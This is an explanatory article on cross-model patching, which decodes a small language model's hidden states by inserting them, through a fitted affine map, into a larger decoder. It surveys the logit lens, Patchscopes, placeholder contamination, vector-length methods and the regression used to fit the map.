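# Cross-model patching: decoding a small language model's hidden states with a larger model

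## Reading a model's hidden state by giving it to another model

Cross-model patching is a technique from interpretability, the study of how trained AI models work internally. Researchers use it to study what a language model has computed partway through a text. The model represents the text internally as long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. A researcher takes one of these lists, converts it into a form that a second model can process, and inserts it into the second model during a run. The second model then writes a description in ordinary words. The second model can be a larger relative of the first, in which case it writes better and stores more facts, some of which the first model may lack.

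### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model given the sentence "Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola" first splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little.

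A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "Wales" can include information from "Princess" and "Diana". The other part, a small neural network called an MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. If h is the vector that a layer receives and F(h) is what the layer adds, the next layer receives h + F(h). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Information stays in it unless a later layer cancels that information by adding its negative.

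A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the Diana sentence has nine tokens, so a model with 40 layers produces 360 hidden states for it. In GPT-type models, a hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. The hidden states at "Wales" therefore depend on "Diana, Princess of Wales" but not on "Angola", which comes later.

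### From single tokens to sentences

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to apply the model's own output step to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied this step to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. It computes LayerNorm(h) · W, where h is the hidden state, W is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling of the vector. The top-scoring tokens were often sensible and usually improved in later layers. In one example from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the words "model with 175" are followed by "billion". The top-scoring token was "million" at an earlier layer and a comma in the last layers.

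The lens only ranks single tokens as candidates for the next word. At "Wales" in the Diana sentence, a perfectly accurate reading might be a comma, which would not show whether the model had connected the words to a particular person. As nostalgebraist noted, hidden states probably hold other information that a list of likely tokens cannot show.

The logit lens works less well on early layers. GPT-2's first layers sometimes gave guesses like "Garland" that had nothing to do with the text. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried the lens on a sample text with GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. One reason is that the logit lens skips the remaining layers, which amounts to assuming that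 they would add nothing. The other is what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. The same feature can take a different form at different depths, and the unembedding matrix fits only the final form. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. It works much better, but it still outputs a list of candidates for the next token.

Patching can turn a hidden state into whole sentences. Patching a model means replacing one of its hidden states with another vector during a run and letting the remaining layers continue from there. Researchers had mostly used this to find out whether an answer depended on a particular hidden state, by replacing that state and checking whether the answer changed. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used it to read hidden states instead. They ran a model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the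 hidden state at "Wales". Then they ran the model on a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a similar entry for Samsung) that ended in a bare "x", and replaced the hidden state at "x" with the saved one. The remaining layers processed the list as if its last entry were whatever the inserted state represented, and the model continued the pattern by writing a description of it.

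In self-decoding, the same model supplies the hidden state and describes it. The results below come from Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training).

| Layer that supplied the hidden state | What the model wrote, in short |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort |
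| 5 | a title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles, famous for beauty and humanitarian work |

The logit lens does badly at these layers. The descriptions show the name coming together from back to front, as attention brings in "Princess" and then "Diana", which no list of next tokens could show. This is one hand-picked example, but Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, saw the same order with other people, places and television shows. They add that the pattern needs study at scale and that the descriptions sometimes contain errors.

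The second text determines the kind of answer the model gives. If that text is "The largest city in x" and the hidden state comes from the name of a country, the natural continuation is a city. In a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) use a list of repeated words, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which leads a model to repeat whatever is in the last position. They took the hidden state at "It" from a text beginning "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret" and inserted it at the question mark, and the model wrote "Patchscopes". This suggests that the hidden state already carried information about what "It" referred to after four layers.

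### Why use a larger decoder

In self-decoding, the same model produces the hidden state and describes it in words. When the description is vague or wrong, we can't tell whether the hidden state lacks the information or the model is too weak to express it. The second possibility is serious for small models, which follow patterns less reliably and write less well.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore proposed giving the hidden state to a more capable model. The model under study is the source model, and the model that writes the description is the decoder. (*Patchscopes* calls the decoder the "target model", while some later work uses that term for the model under study.) If a strong decoder produces a good description where the small model failed, the obvious interpretation is that the hidden state already contained the information but the small model could not express it.

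The decoder usually comes from the same family as the model it decodes. Models in a family share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and most of their training data, but differ in size, as Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B do. Their hidden states are more alike than those of unrelated models, but they are still not interchangeable. The larger model's vectors generally have more dimensions. The two models may also use different directions to represent the same concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate all the vectors in a model's residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads or writes them to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Training therefore doesn't force two models into the same orientation, and the direction that marks royalty in one may have no particular meaning in the other. Researchers translate between the models with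 an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, which they fit on example texts. Hussein and colleagues call it surprising that such a simple map is enough.

In the first test of the idea, Vicuna 13B's descriptions of Vicuna 7B's hidden states were generally closer to Wikipedia's wording than Vicuna 7B's own descriptions were. This is encouraging, but similarity to Wikipedia measures how accurately a description fits its subject, such as Diana, not how accurately it reflects what Vicuna 7B's hidden state contains.

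### Three places a description can come from

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged that the description may contain information that was not in the hidden state, because the layers that run after the insertion can add information. Moving the hidden state out of its original text guarantees only that nothing more from that text can reach the description.

Look again at the description from layer 6. The name and title are in the input text. The years 1961–1997 are not. It may be that the first six layers of the source model recalled the years from its weights and added them to the hidden state, in which case the description reports something that the source model did. It may also be that the hidden state carried little beyond the identity of the person, and that the decoder supplied the years afterwards. So a description can contain

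- information from the input text,
- information that the source model added while processing that text,
- information that the decoder added while writing.

In self-decoding, the source model and the decoder have the same weights, so Vicuna 13B has stored the years wherever they entered. A larger decoder may supply facts that the small model hasn't stored. Suppose a small model's weights hold the wrong birth year for Diana, say 1951, and a larger decoder describes its hidden state with the year 1961. The description is correct about Diana but wrong about the small model, and any score based on factual accuracy will count it as a success. The better informed the decoder is, the more often this can happen, and the harder it is to notice, because the descriptions look so good.

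Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this worry in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged when a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In their example, a decoder is asked which country a person called Alice comes from. It might find the answer in the source model's hidden state, or it might recover only the name "Alice" and answer from what its own weights hold about her. The reader sees a country either way and can't tell which happened. They conclude from their experiments that a decoder can be "too expressive", because when it has facts that the source model lacks, it tends to fill in answers from those facts.

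They also doubt the value of descriptions that merely restate the input, since the researcher already has the input. That seems right for a question like Alice's country, but a little too strong for a single hidden state. Everything in the progression from "a country in the United Kingdom" to a princess's title could in principle come from four words of input plus general knowledge, but the order in which it appears is evidence about the layer at which information from "Princess" reached the position of "Wales" in the source model. Where input information has reached and whether it survives are facts about the model's processing, though much more modest ones than "the small model knows when Diana was born".

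### From vision networks to language models

Joining parts of two networks is older than large language models. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, replaced the early layers of an image classifier, AlexNet, with the early layers of other networks and put a small trainable "stitching layer" at the join. Without the stitching layer, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong. With it, and with early layers from a network trained on the same images, the error was between 43% and 50% depending on where they made the join, against 43% for the intact AlexNet. In 2021 Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, showed that a single affine layer is often enough to join two vision networks that differ only in their random starting weights, with little loss of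 accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, worried that a powerful enough stitching layer could learn the task by itself. They kept theirs simple and, as a check, stitched the bottom of an untrained network to the top of a trained one, which performed poorly, as it should if the stitching layer cannot learn the task alone. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes. They got high accuracy even from some joins between layers at very different depths, and suspected that their stitches were finding unfamiliar vectors that happened to produce the right answers instead of reproducing the vectors that the receiving layers normally get. *Patchscopes*, which appeared in January 2024, cites this line of work and was the first to propose a larger language model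 as the decoder for a smaller one. The upper half of a stitched image classifier does not receive the picture, so if it labels a whole test set correctly, the information that tells one picture from another must have come across the join. Accurate output is weaker evidence of this when the decoder is a language model, because a language model that receives only a famous person's name can write an accurate paragraph about them.

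## How a small model's hidden state is inserted into a larger model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Vicuna 7B as the source model and Vicuna 13B as the decoder. Vicuna 7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. To read the smaller model's hidden state at "Wales" after layer 5, a researcher runs Vicuna 7B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saves only that hidden state. An affine map, fitted beforehand on example texts, turns the 4,096 numbers into 5,120.

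The decoder then runs on the target prompt, which ends in a placeholder such as "x". Layers 1 to 5 process the prompt as usual. After layer 5, the researcher overwrites the hidden state at "x" with the mapped vector, and layers 6 to 40 continue from there. The output of layer 40 at that position gives the first token of the description. The decoder appends this token to the prompt and runs again to get the next one, until the description is complete.

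### The five choices

In the notation of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, four symbols identify the hidden state to read: the source text S, the position i, the source model M and the source layer ℓ. A Patchscope is a particular setting of five more symbols, (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*), which specify what to do with that state.

| Symbol | Choice | Value when Vicuna 13B describes Vicuna 7B's states |
|---|---|---|
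| T | target prompt | three names with short descriptions, then "x" |
| i\* | target position | the last token, "x" |
| f | map | affine, from 4,096 numbers to 5,120 |
| M\* | decoder | Vicuna 13B |
| ℓ\* | target layer | the same number as the source layer |

The whole intervention is to replace r with f(h), where h is the hidden state of the source model M at position i after layer ℓ, and r is the hidden state of the decoder M\* at position i\* after layer ℓ\*. In self-decoding, M\* is M, and f usually leaves the vector unchanged. The logit lens also fits this scheme, because it puts the unchanged state into the model's own last layer. No layers remain after that to combine the state with the prompt T, so the choice of T makes no difference.

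In pseudocode:

```
h = state of source_model on S, after layer l, at position i
v = f(h)

text = T
repeat until the description ends:
    H = decoder.embed(text)              # one vector per token
    for k = 1 to 40:
        H = decoder.layer_k(H)
        if k == l_star:
            H at position i_star = v     # the patch
    next_token = most likely token, given H at the last position
    text = text + next_token

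return everything in text after T
```

The patch is inside the loop because each new token requires another pass through the decoder. Real implementations store the results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them, which gives the same output.

### What the target prompt draws out

To patch between models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used two target prompts. One is the token-identity prompt, "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ...; tokk", where each tok is a random token and the hidden state is inserted at the last one. Like the "cat->cat" list, it leads the decoder to repeat whatever the last position holds. In the middle and late layers of a language model, that is often the token the model is about to predict, so the prompt can reveal how early the source model's next-word prediction is settled. Researchers can check the decoded token against the source model's final output, without an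 outside source of facts.

The exact tokens matter little. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried five random sets with LLaMA2 13B decoding its own hidden states and got similar results, particularly in the upper layers. When they replaced the repeated pairs with meaningless padding, the readings were less accurate overall, so the pattern itself contributes to accuracy.

The entity-description prompt, which is the list from the Diana example, draws out a phrase instead of a token. It has entries for Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a bare "x". The researchers picked the three names at random and took the descriptions from Wikipedia. The decoder treats the inserted state as the start of a fourth entry, and sometimes as only part of a name. When Vicuna 13B decoded its own state at the end of "Will Smith" after layer 1, it continued with "sonian" and described a museum complex in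 Washington. Pythia 12B, from another model family, continued its own layer-1 state with "& Wesson", the firearms manufacturer. Both models identified the actor within two more layers.

As with Diana, the prompt shows how much of a name has reached the last token. After layer 1, the state held "Smith" but apparently not "Will". Whether the continuation names a museum or a gun maker depends on the associations of the model that writes it. In self-decoding, that model is the one under study, but in cross-model patching it is the decoder, whose associations the smaller model may not share.

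The wording of the prompt can also determine whether the output carries any information from the inserted vector, so a failure with one prompt does not show that the vector holds none. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a self-decoding test in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct was given an average of its own hidden states over a scientific document. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When given the opening "The following is a scientific abstract", it wrote text that carried information about the topic.

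### Which layer to insert at

Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B have different depths, so "the same layer" could mean the same layer number or the same fraction of total depth. Layer 16 is halfway through the smaller model but only 40% of the way through the larger one, whose halfway point is layer 20. Ghandeharioun and colleagues matched layer numbers in their entity-description experiment. They read only the first ten layers, where the two conventions differ by at most two or three layers. For late layers, the gap grows to eight. The affine map can compensate for some of this mismatch, since researchers can fit a separate map for any pair of layers.

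The placeholder causes a worse problem. The patch replaces the state at "x" after the target layer, ℓ\*, but until then the position holds the decoder's ordinary representation of the letter x. This does not affect the first token of the description, because the decoder computes it from the overwritten position, and the earlier words of the prompt cannot contain information about an "x" that comes after them. Every later token, however, passes through the decoder from layer 1, so its attention can pick up the old "x" in layers 1 to ℓ\* and the inserted state only above ℓ\*. The old "x" is therefore available in five of the decoder's 40 layers when the target layer is 5, and in half of them when it is 20.

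Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Their clearest example is Vicuna 13B decoding its own states for "Paris Hilton", with the target layer equal to the source layer. After layer 1, the model completed "ton" as "tony", a type of pasta. Layers 2 to 4 gave the hotel company, and layers 5 and 6 gave "Socialite and television personality". At layer 7 the description became "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 it was "x is a placeholder". The layer 10 description of James Bond was a mixture, "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". But Queen Victoria was still described as a British queen at layer 10, and the published examples from Pythia 12B show no contamination.

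In the Paris Hilton sequence, the source and target layers rose together, so either could have changed the description. The sequence therefore doesn't show that Vicuna 13B loses information about her after layer 6. A cleaner test would vary only the source layer. In a self-decoding experiment with GPT-J, the researchers tried every combination of source and target layers. The model recovered facts such as a country's largest city less often when they inserted the state at a late layer, which they attribute to the leftover "x".

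Changing the placeholder may not help much. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports that the choice of placeholder made little difference to accuracy on simple tasks, as long as the placeholder was neutral and always formed a single token. But that test didn't measure whether descriptions drifted towards the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest patching several layers at once.

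Inserting the state before layer 1, in place of the placeholder's original token vector, removes the contamination completely because no earlier "x" remains, but it gives the decoder's first layers something very unlike their normal input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried this with states from a model's middle-to-late layers, using a copy of the same model as the decoder. The copy wrote nonsense until they trained it. An early target layer is therefore attractive only with a map or some training to compensate for the difference in depth.

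### The length of the inserted vector

The length of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The decoder can misread an inserted vector that has the right direction but the wrong length, because the vector sets the length of the state that later layers update. In each layer, the attention part and the MLP work on a normalised copy of the state, so their output depends mainly on its direction. The model then adds that output to the unnormalised state in the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the state. If the state has length 100, its direction turns by about 6 degrees. If it has length 10, its direction turns by 45 degrees, and one layer has largely changed what the state represents. If it has length 1,000, its direction turns by about half a degree, and the decoder's layers can hardly change it.

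When the mapped vector simply overwrites the decoder's hidden state, the map determines the vector's length. If the map was fitted to the decoder's real hidden states, this length should be roughly what the next layer normally receives. Other methods set the length explicitly.

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, multiply the state by a number α before inserting it. In self-decoding, the unamplified layer-4 state for "Alexander the Great" produced "Barack Obama: 44th President", but with α = 3 it produced "Ancient Greek king". Without amplification, the correct reading appeared only at layer 6. Too large an α distorts the result, so their software tries several values and automatically picks the best one using a measure of similarity in meaning. That makes their success rates hard to interpret, because the best of several attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if amplification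 does nothing. In the Alexander example, though, the vector's direction was the same both times, so the wrong answer did not mean that the information was missing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every vector to the same length. Their trained decoder was sensitive to this length and worked best when it was much greater than that of an ordinary token vector. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the 75th percentile of the state lengths in the source layer. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, which is what one would expect from the arithmetic above. In informal experiments, a learned affine map worked slightly better than a fixed length.

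Norm-matched addition keeps the placeholder's state and adds to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use it in decoders that they train to answer questions about hidden states. If r is the decoder's state at the placeholder and v is the source state, the new state is

r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖.

The source state is rescaled to the length of r, so it contributes only its direction. Karvonen and colleagues adopted this method after overwriting caused trouble in training. The length of the placeholder's state at the second layer, where they made the replacement, had grown 100,000-fold. This growth can't happen in a decoder that isn't trained, because its weights don't change.

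Addition has a drawback for an untrained decoder, which hasn't learned to disregard the placeholder's contribution. If r and v are at right angles, the new state points 45 degrees away from the source direction, halfway towards "x". *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) includes an extra factor s in front of the added term. At s = 2, the angle falls to about 27 degrees.

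| Method | New state at the placeholder | What sets the length | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | f(h) | the fitted map | Ghandeharioun and colleagues |
| Amplified overwriting | αh | the source state, times a chosen α | Jacobi and Niv |
| Rescaled overwriting | α · h/‖h‖ | a constant | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Norm-matched addition | r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖ | the placeholder's own state | Karvonen and colleagues |

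Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, compared two of these on trained decoders for Qwen3-8B. Every run that replaced the token vector with a rescaled state did substantially worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer, although they did not test this formally. They argue that the first layer changes the residual stream far more than later layers do, so a state from deeper in the model fits in better after that change. Doubling the strength of the addition helped slightly overall and raised their score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They suggest that a single token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, and that a longer added vector helps overcome this.

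In all of these comparisons, the decoder was a copy of the source model or a fine-tuned version of it. They show that length matters, but not which method suits a small source model and a larger decoder. Overwriting with a fitted map seems the natural default there, since the map is needed anyway to change the number of dimensions.

### What the operation guarantees

After the patch, the decoder has no access to the source text. Everything that the description owes to that text must have passed through one vector, f(h). So if the researcher keeps all five choices fixed and two source texts lead to systematically different descriptions, the hidden states must have differed in a way that survived the map. In the terms of information theory, if Y is the description, then

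I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; h),

where I(S; Y) is the number of bits that the description provides about which source text the researcher used, and I(S; h) is the number that the hidden state provides. No decoder can get around this limit, however large it is.

The limit applies to information about which text went in, not to facts about the world. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested their entity prompt on 400 names. Identifying one of them takes fewer than nine bits. If a hidden state held only those bits, a decoder that has learned the relevant facts could still write a correct paragraph about each person or place, because the layers after the patch can supply the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same concern about their own decoder, which could infer and describe something that isn't in the hidden state. This is why Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that a Patchscope reveals whether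 information can be decoded from a state with the help of the computation that follows.

The guarantee also depends on fixing the settings in advance. If a researcher picks the best layer or α by checking the outputs against the right answer, some of the information in the chosen description comes from the answer key rather than the hidden state. In the GPT-J experiment, for example, an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it within 20 tokens.

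A vague or wrong description may mean that the source model's hidden state lacks the information, but it can also result from insertion at a late layer of the target model, an unsuitable prompt, or a vector of the wrong length.

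## Fitting the map between the two models' hidden spaces

The individual numbers in one model's vectors have no clear counterparts in another's, so padding Vicuna 7B's 4,096 numbers with zeros to reach Vicuna 13B's 5,120 would not produce a vector that Vicuna 13B could use. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares Pythia-160M with other language models, axis by axis. The average matching score was 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's space. The score was higher without the rotation in all 12 pairs of models, so the axes are not completely arbitrary, but the difference is far too small to rely on.

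Related models share the overall arrangement of their hidden states. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports strong alignment between Qwen models of different sizes and only weak alignment between families. A map that rotates, stretches and shifts the smaller model's space can use this shared arrangement, but researchers have to estimate the map from examples.

### Pairing the states

To fit the map, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and saves the vectors h from the small model's source layer and h\* from the larger model's target layer at the same token position. Models in one family use the same tokenizer, so each position holds the same token in both. Tokens can differ between families, so Gorbett and Jana (2026) matched them in *Ventriloquist LLMs* by where in the text each token ends, counted in characters.

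The researcher then looks for the matrix A and the constant vector b that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

‖Ah + b − h\*‖².

This is ordinary linear regression, and it has an exact solution. Let m and m\* be the average states of the small and the larger model. Let C be the covariance matrix of the small model's states, which records how their 4,096 numbers vary together, and let D be the matrix of covariances between the larger model's numbers and the small model's. Then

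A = DC⁻¹ and b = m\* − Am.

The map sends the small model's average state to the larger model's average state. It turns each deviation from the small model's average into the deviation from the larger model's average that usually accompanies it.

The only target is the hidden state that the larger model produces when given the same text directly. The texts need no labels, and the formula doesn't refer to their subject. This makes fitting easy, but the map also depends on how the larger model represents each text.

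Ghandeharioun and colleagues took 12,000 random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used 10,000 to fit their maps and 2,000 to test them. They cut each passage at a random length, which varied the position of the hidden state, and took one pair of states from each.

### Twenty-one million numbers from ten thousand pairs

For Vicuna, A has 5,120 × 4,096 entries and b has 5,120, so the map has about 21 million parameters. Fitting it amounts to running 5,120 separate regressions, one for each number in the larger model's vector. Each regression has 4,097 unknowns and 10,000 data points.

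That is enough for a unique solution, but the solution would be imprecise. If the inputs were normally distributed and the noise had constant size, the squared error on new texts would be about 10,000/(10,000 − 4,097) ≈ 1.7 times that of the best possible affine map. On the fitting texts, it would be 0.59 times that of the best map, because the regression partly fits their noise. The error on the fitting texts would therefore understate the error on new texts by a factor of nearly three.

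Real hidden states make this worse because they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The factor C⁻¹ divides by the variance, so where the small model's states barely vary, a chance pattern in 10,000 passages can produce a huge coefficient. To counter this, ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared entries of A, which changes the solution to A = D(C + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with variance s, the penalty multiplies the ordinary coefficient by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its coefficient, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. The objective that Ghandeharioun and colleagues give has no such penalty.

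The penalty can hide details of the small model's hidden states, because a faint distinction between two similar people may lie in the low-variance directions that ridge regression suppresses. More data is the better remedy, and it is easy to get, since every token in a passage can supply a pair. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used 180,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens for a map from 2,304 to 3,584 dimensions. With that many tokens, the textbook formula gives an excess error well below 1%, but the true figure is higher because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

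Adding more text of the same kind won't help with subjects that the fitting texts leave out. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using general text such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews. They then used the mapped vectors to sort questions by type. Accuracy was 58–66%, against 95–97% with the kind of vectors the classifier was trained on. For sorting news stories, accuracy fell less, from 92–93% to 71–86%.

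### Orthogonal maps and maps trained on text

An orthogonal map can only rotate and reflect the small model's space, whereas least squares and ridge regression can also stretch, shrink or discard directions in it. To find the orthogonal map, the researcher solves the Procrustes problem, which means minimising the same squared error under the condition AᵀA = I. If the singular value decomposition of D is UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal, then A = UVᵀ. When the larger model has more dimensions, this map places the small model's space inside the larger one. It preserves distances, so two source states that are 3 apart are still 3 apart afterwards. The map therefore can't exaggerate a faint difference in the small model or erase a strong one. It also can't change the length of a deviation from the average, so if the larger model's states are typically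 longer, the researcher has to add a scale factor.

| Map | What the fit minimises | What it can do to the source state |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | squared distance to the larger model's states | stretch, shrink or drop any direction |
| Ridge | the same, plus a penalty on large entries of A | the same, with extra shrinking where source states vary little |
| Orthogonal | squared distance, using only rotations and reflections | turn the space, keeping all distances |
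| Trained through the decoder | the decoder's error in predicting text | anything affine that improves the text |

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports that earlier work found orthogonal maps usually more stable and better performing than unconstrained ones. The largest difference is in *Atlas-Alignment*, where Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) matched features of Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features of Gemma 2 2B. Linear regression scored 0.03 and the orthogonal map 0.97 on a retrieval measure where 1 means the right feature always ranks first. But they matched directions between model families, using each feature's highest activation in a text, and never inserted a state into a decoder. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, note that Csiszárik and colleagues found orthogonal maps unpromising for joining two vision networks.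 An orthogonal map between a small language model and a larger decoder is worth trying as a check on least squares, but neither result shows which will give better descriptions.

A researcher can also train A and b on the larger model's output instead of matching its hidden states. Both models stay frozen, and training adjusts the map until the decoder predicts the right text. This should suit the decoder better, because training doesn't penalize errors in directions that have no effect on the decoder's later layers. But the map may learn to produce vectors that never occur when the decoder runs normally and that happen to produce the right answer.

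Balogh and Jelasity found signs of this in image classifiers. They joined layers within a single network to test which layer each one resembled most. The correct answer was always the layer itself. Maps fitted by least squares gave that answer every time. Maps trained on the classification task gave it in 64% of cases for one architecture and 24% for another, because joining quite different layers sometimes classified images better than joining a layer to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to vectors that are unlike the receiving layers' usual inputs but still lead to correct classifications. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes a related failure, first reported by Smith and colleagues, in which a trained join uses cues in the images that neither network had learned to use.

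Such a map has even more to exploit when the decoder is a language model. If the training texts are correct descriptions of famous people, training rewards any vector that makes the decoder write those descriptions, whether or not the small model's state supports them. Fitting by least squares at least uses a target state that the decoder would normally have.

### What the map leaves out

The product Ah can't span more dimensions than h has, so Vicuna 7B's mapped states lie in a slice of at most 4,096 dimensions within Vicuna 13B's 5,120-dimensional space. In the remaining 1,024 directions, every mapped state has the same value, which comes from b, so the decoder doesn't receive any information that Vicuna 13B's own states normally hold there.

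A matrix with more rows than columns can carry every difference between two of the small model's states into the larger space, but fitting it by least squares doesn't ensure this. The fit gives weight to a direction in the small model's space only if that direction helps predict the larger model's state. If the small model records something that the larger model doesn't represent at that layer, the fit treats it as noise. That information may be what the researcher hoped to find, because it is specific to the small model.

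When a small-model state is compatible with several larger-model states, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is their average. An unrestricted map fitted by least squares would return this average for each small-model state, and an affine map returns the closest affine approximation to it.

Mapped states vary less than the larger model's real states because the map predicts averages. If the map accounts for 64% of the variance in the real states, the mapped states spread only √0.64 = 0.8 times as far around their mean. The decoder therefore gets a vector that is usually slightly closer to the mean than a real state would be.

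### An invented example

Suppose a small model has learned that A and B are both footballers but nothing that distinguishes them, and it produces the same hidden state for both names. The larger model has learned that A is Brazilian and B is Danish. Along one direction, its hidden state has the value +10 for A and −10 for B. In the fitting texts, 90% of the mentions are of A.

The map receives the same input for both players, so it must give the same output. The value with the smallest average squared error is

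0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

This is close to what the decoder normally has for A, so the decoder will probably describe a Brazilian footballer without any sign of doubt, even when the small model has just read B's name. If the researcher scores the descriptions on texts with the same mix of names, 90% will be correct. The small model will seem able to tell the two players apart, although its hidden states contain no information about which one the text named.

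The error arises because the larger model distinguishes A from B, the fitting texts determine which side of that distinction the mapped state falls on, and the decoder's remaining layers add the nationality. The decoder gives the same description for both names, so the description can't be used to tell which one was in the text, and the previous section's limit on information still holds. If the fitting texts mentioned both players equally often, the mapped value would be 0, which the larger model never produces for either player, and the description might be vague or about someone else. If the fit minimised the plain distance, as Bello and colleagues write their objective, instead of its square, the best output in the 90% case would be exactly +10, and the decoder would receive A's state unmixed with B's.

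So the map can add distinctions that the small model doesn't make, before the decoder generates any output. It can add only a limited amount, though, because the same A and b apply to every text. An affine map from 4,096 dimensions is completely determined by its outputs at 4,097 suitably chosen points, so it can't store a separate entry for every person, place and film. In the example, the map could be fitted to give the best value for one hidden state. In a real fit, thousands of other states constrain that value, and most footballers never appear in 10,000 passages. A map can learn general tendencies instead. If the larger model represents most footballers as men, and the small model represents only that someone is a footballer, the map will tend to add "man". It can't add a particular player's birth year unless the small model's state indicates that player or year.

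The same rigidity preserves some of the small model's mistakes. One example is the small model that wrongly stores 1951 as Diana's year of birth. If both models represent decades in a regular way, fitting the map on many other people matches the small model's direction for the 1950s to the larger model's. The same mapping applies to Diana, so the error should reach the decoder intact. The decoder may still replace 1951 with the year stored in its own weights, but that is a separate problem.

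A more flexible map, such as a neural network with several layers, fits better but offers less of this protection. It can treat different regions of the small model's space differently, so it can fit more exceptions. If a flexible map gives much better descriptions than an affine one, the improvement may come from information the map learned.

### Evidence from models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps within three model families. They trained a map from the small model to the larger one together with a map back, using squared error and a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They fixed a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer in the larger model whose states correlated best with its own. They then built hybrids in which the small model's early layers read the text, the map carried over the state at every position, and the larger model's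 later layers predicted the next token. Lower losses are better, and giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would produce a loss of 10.8.

| Pair | Small model alone | Larger model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

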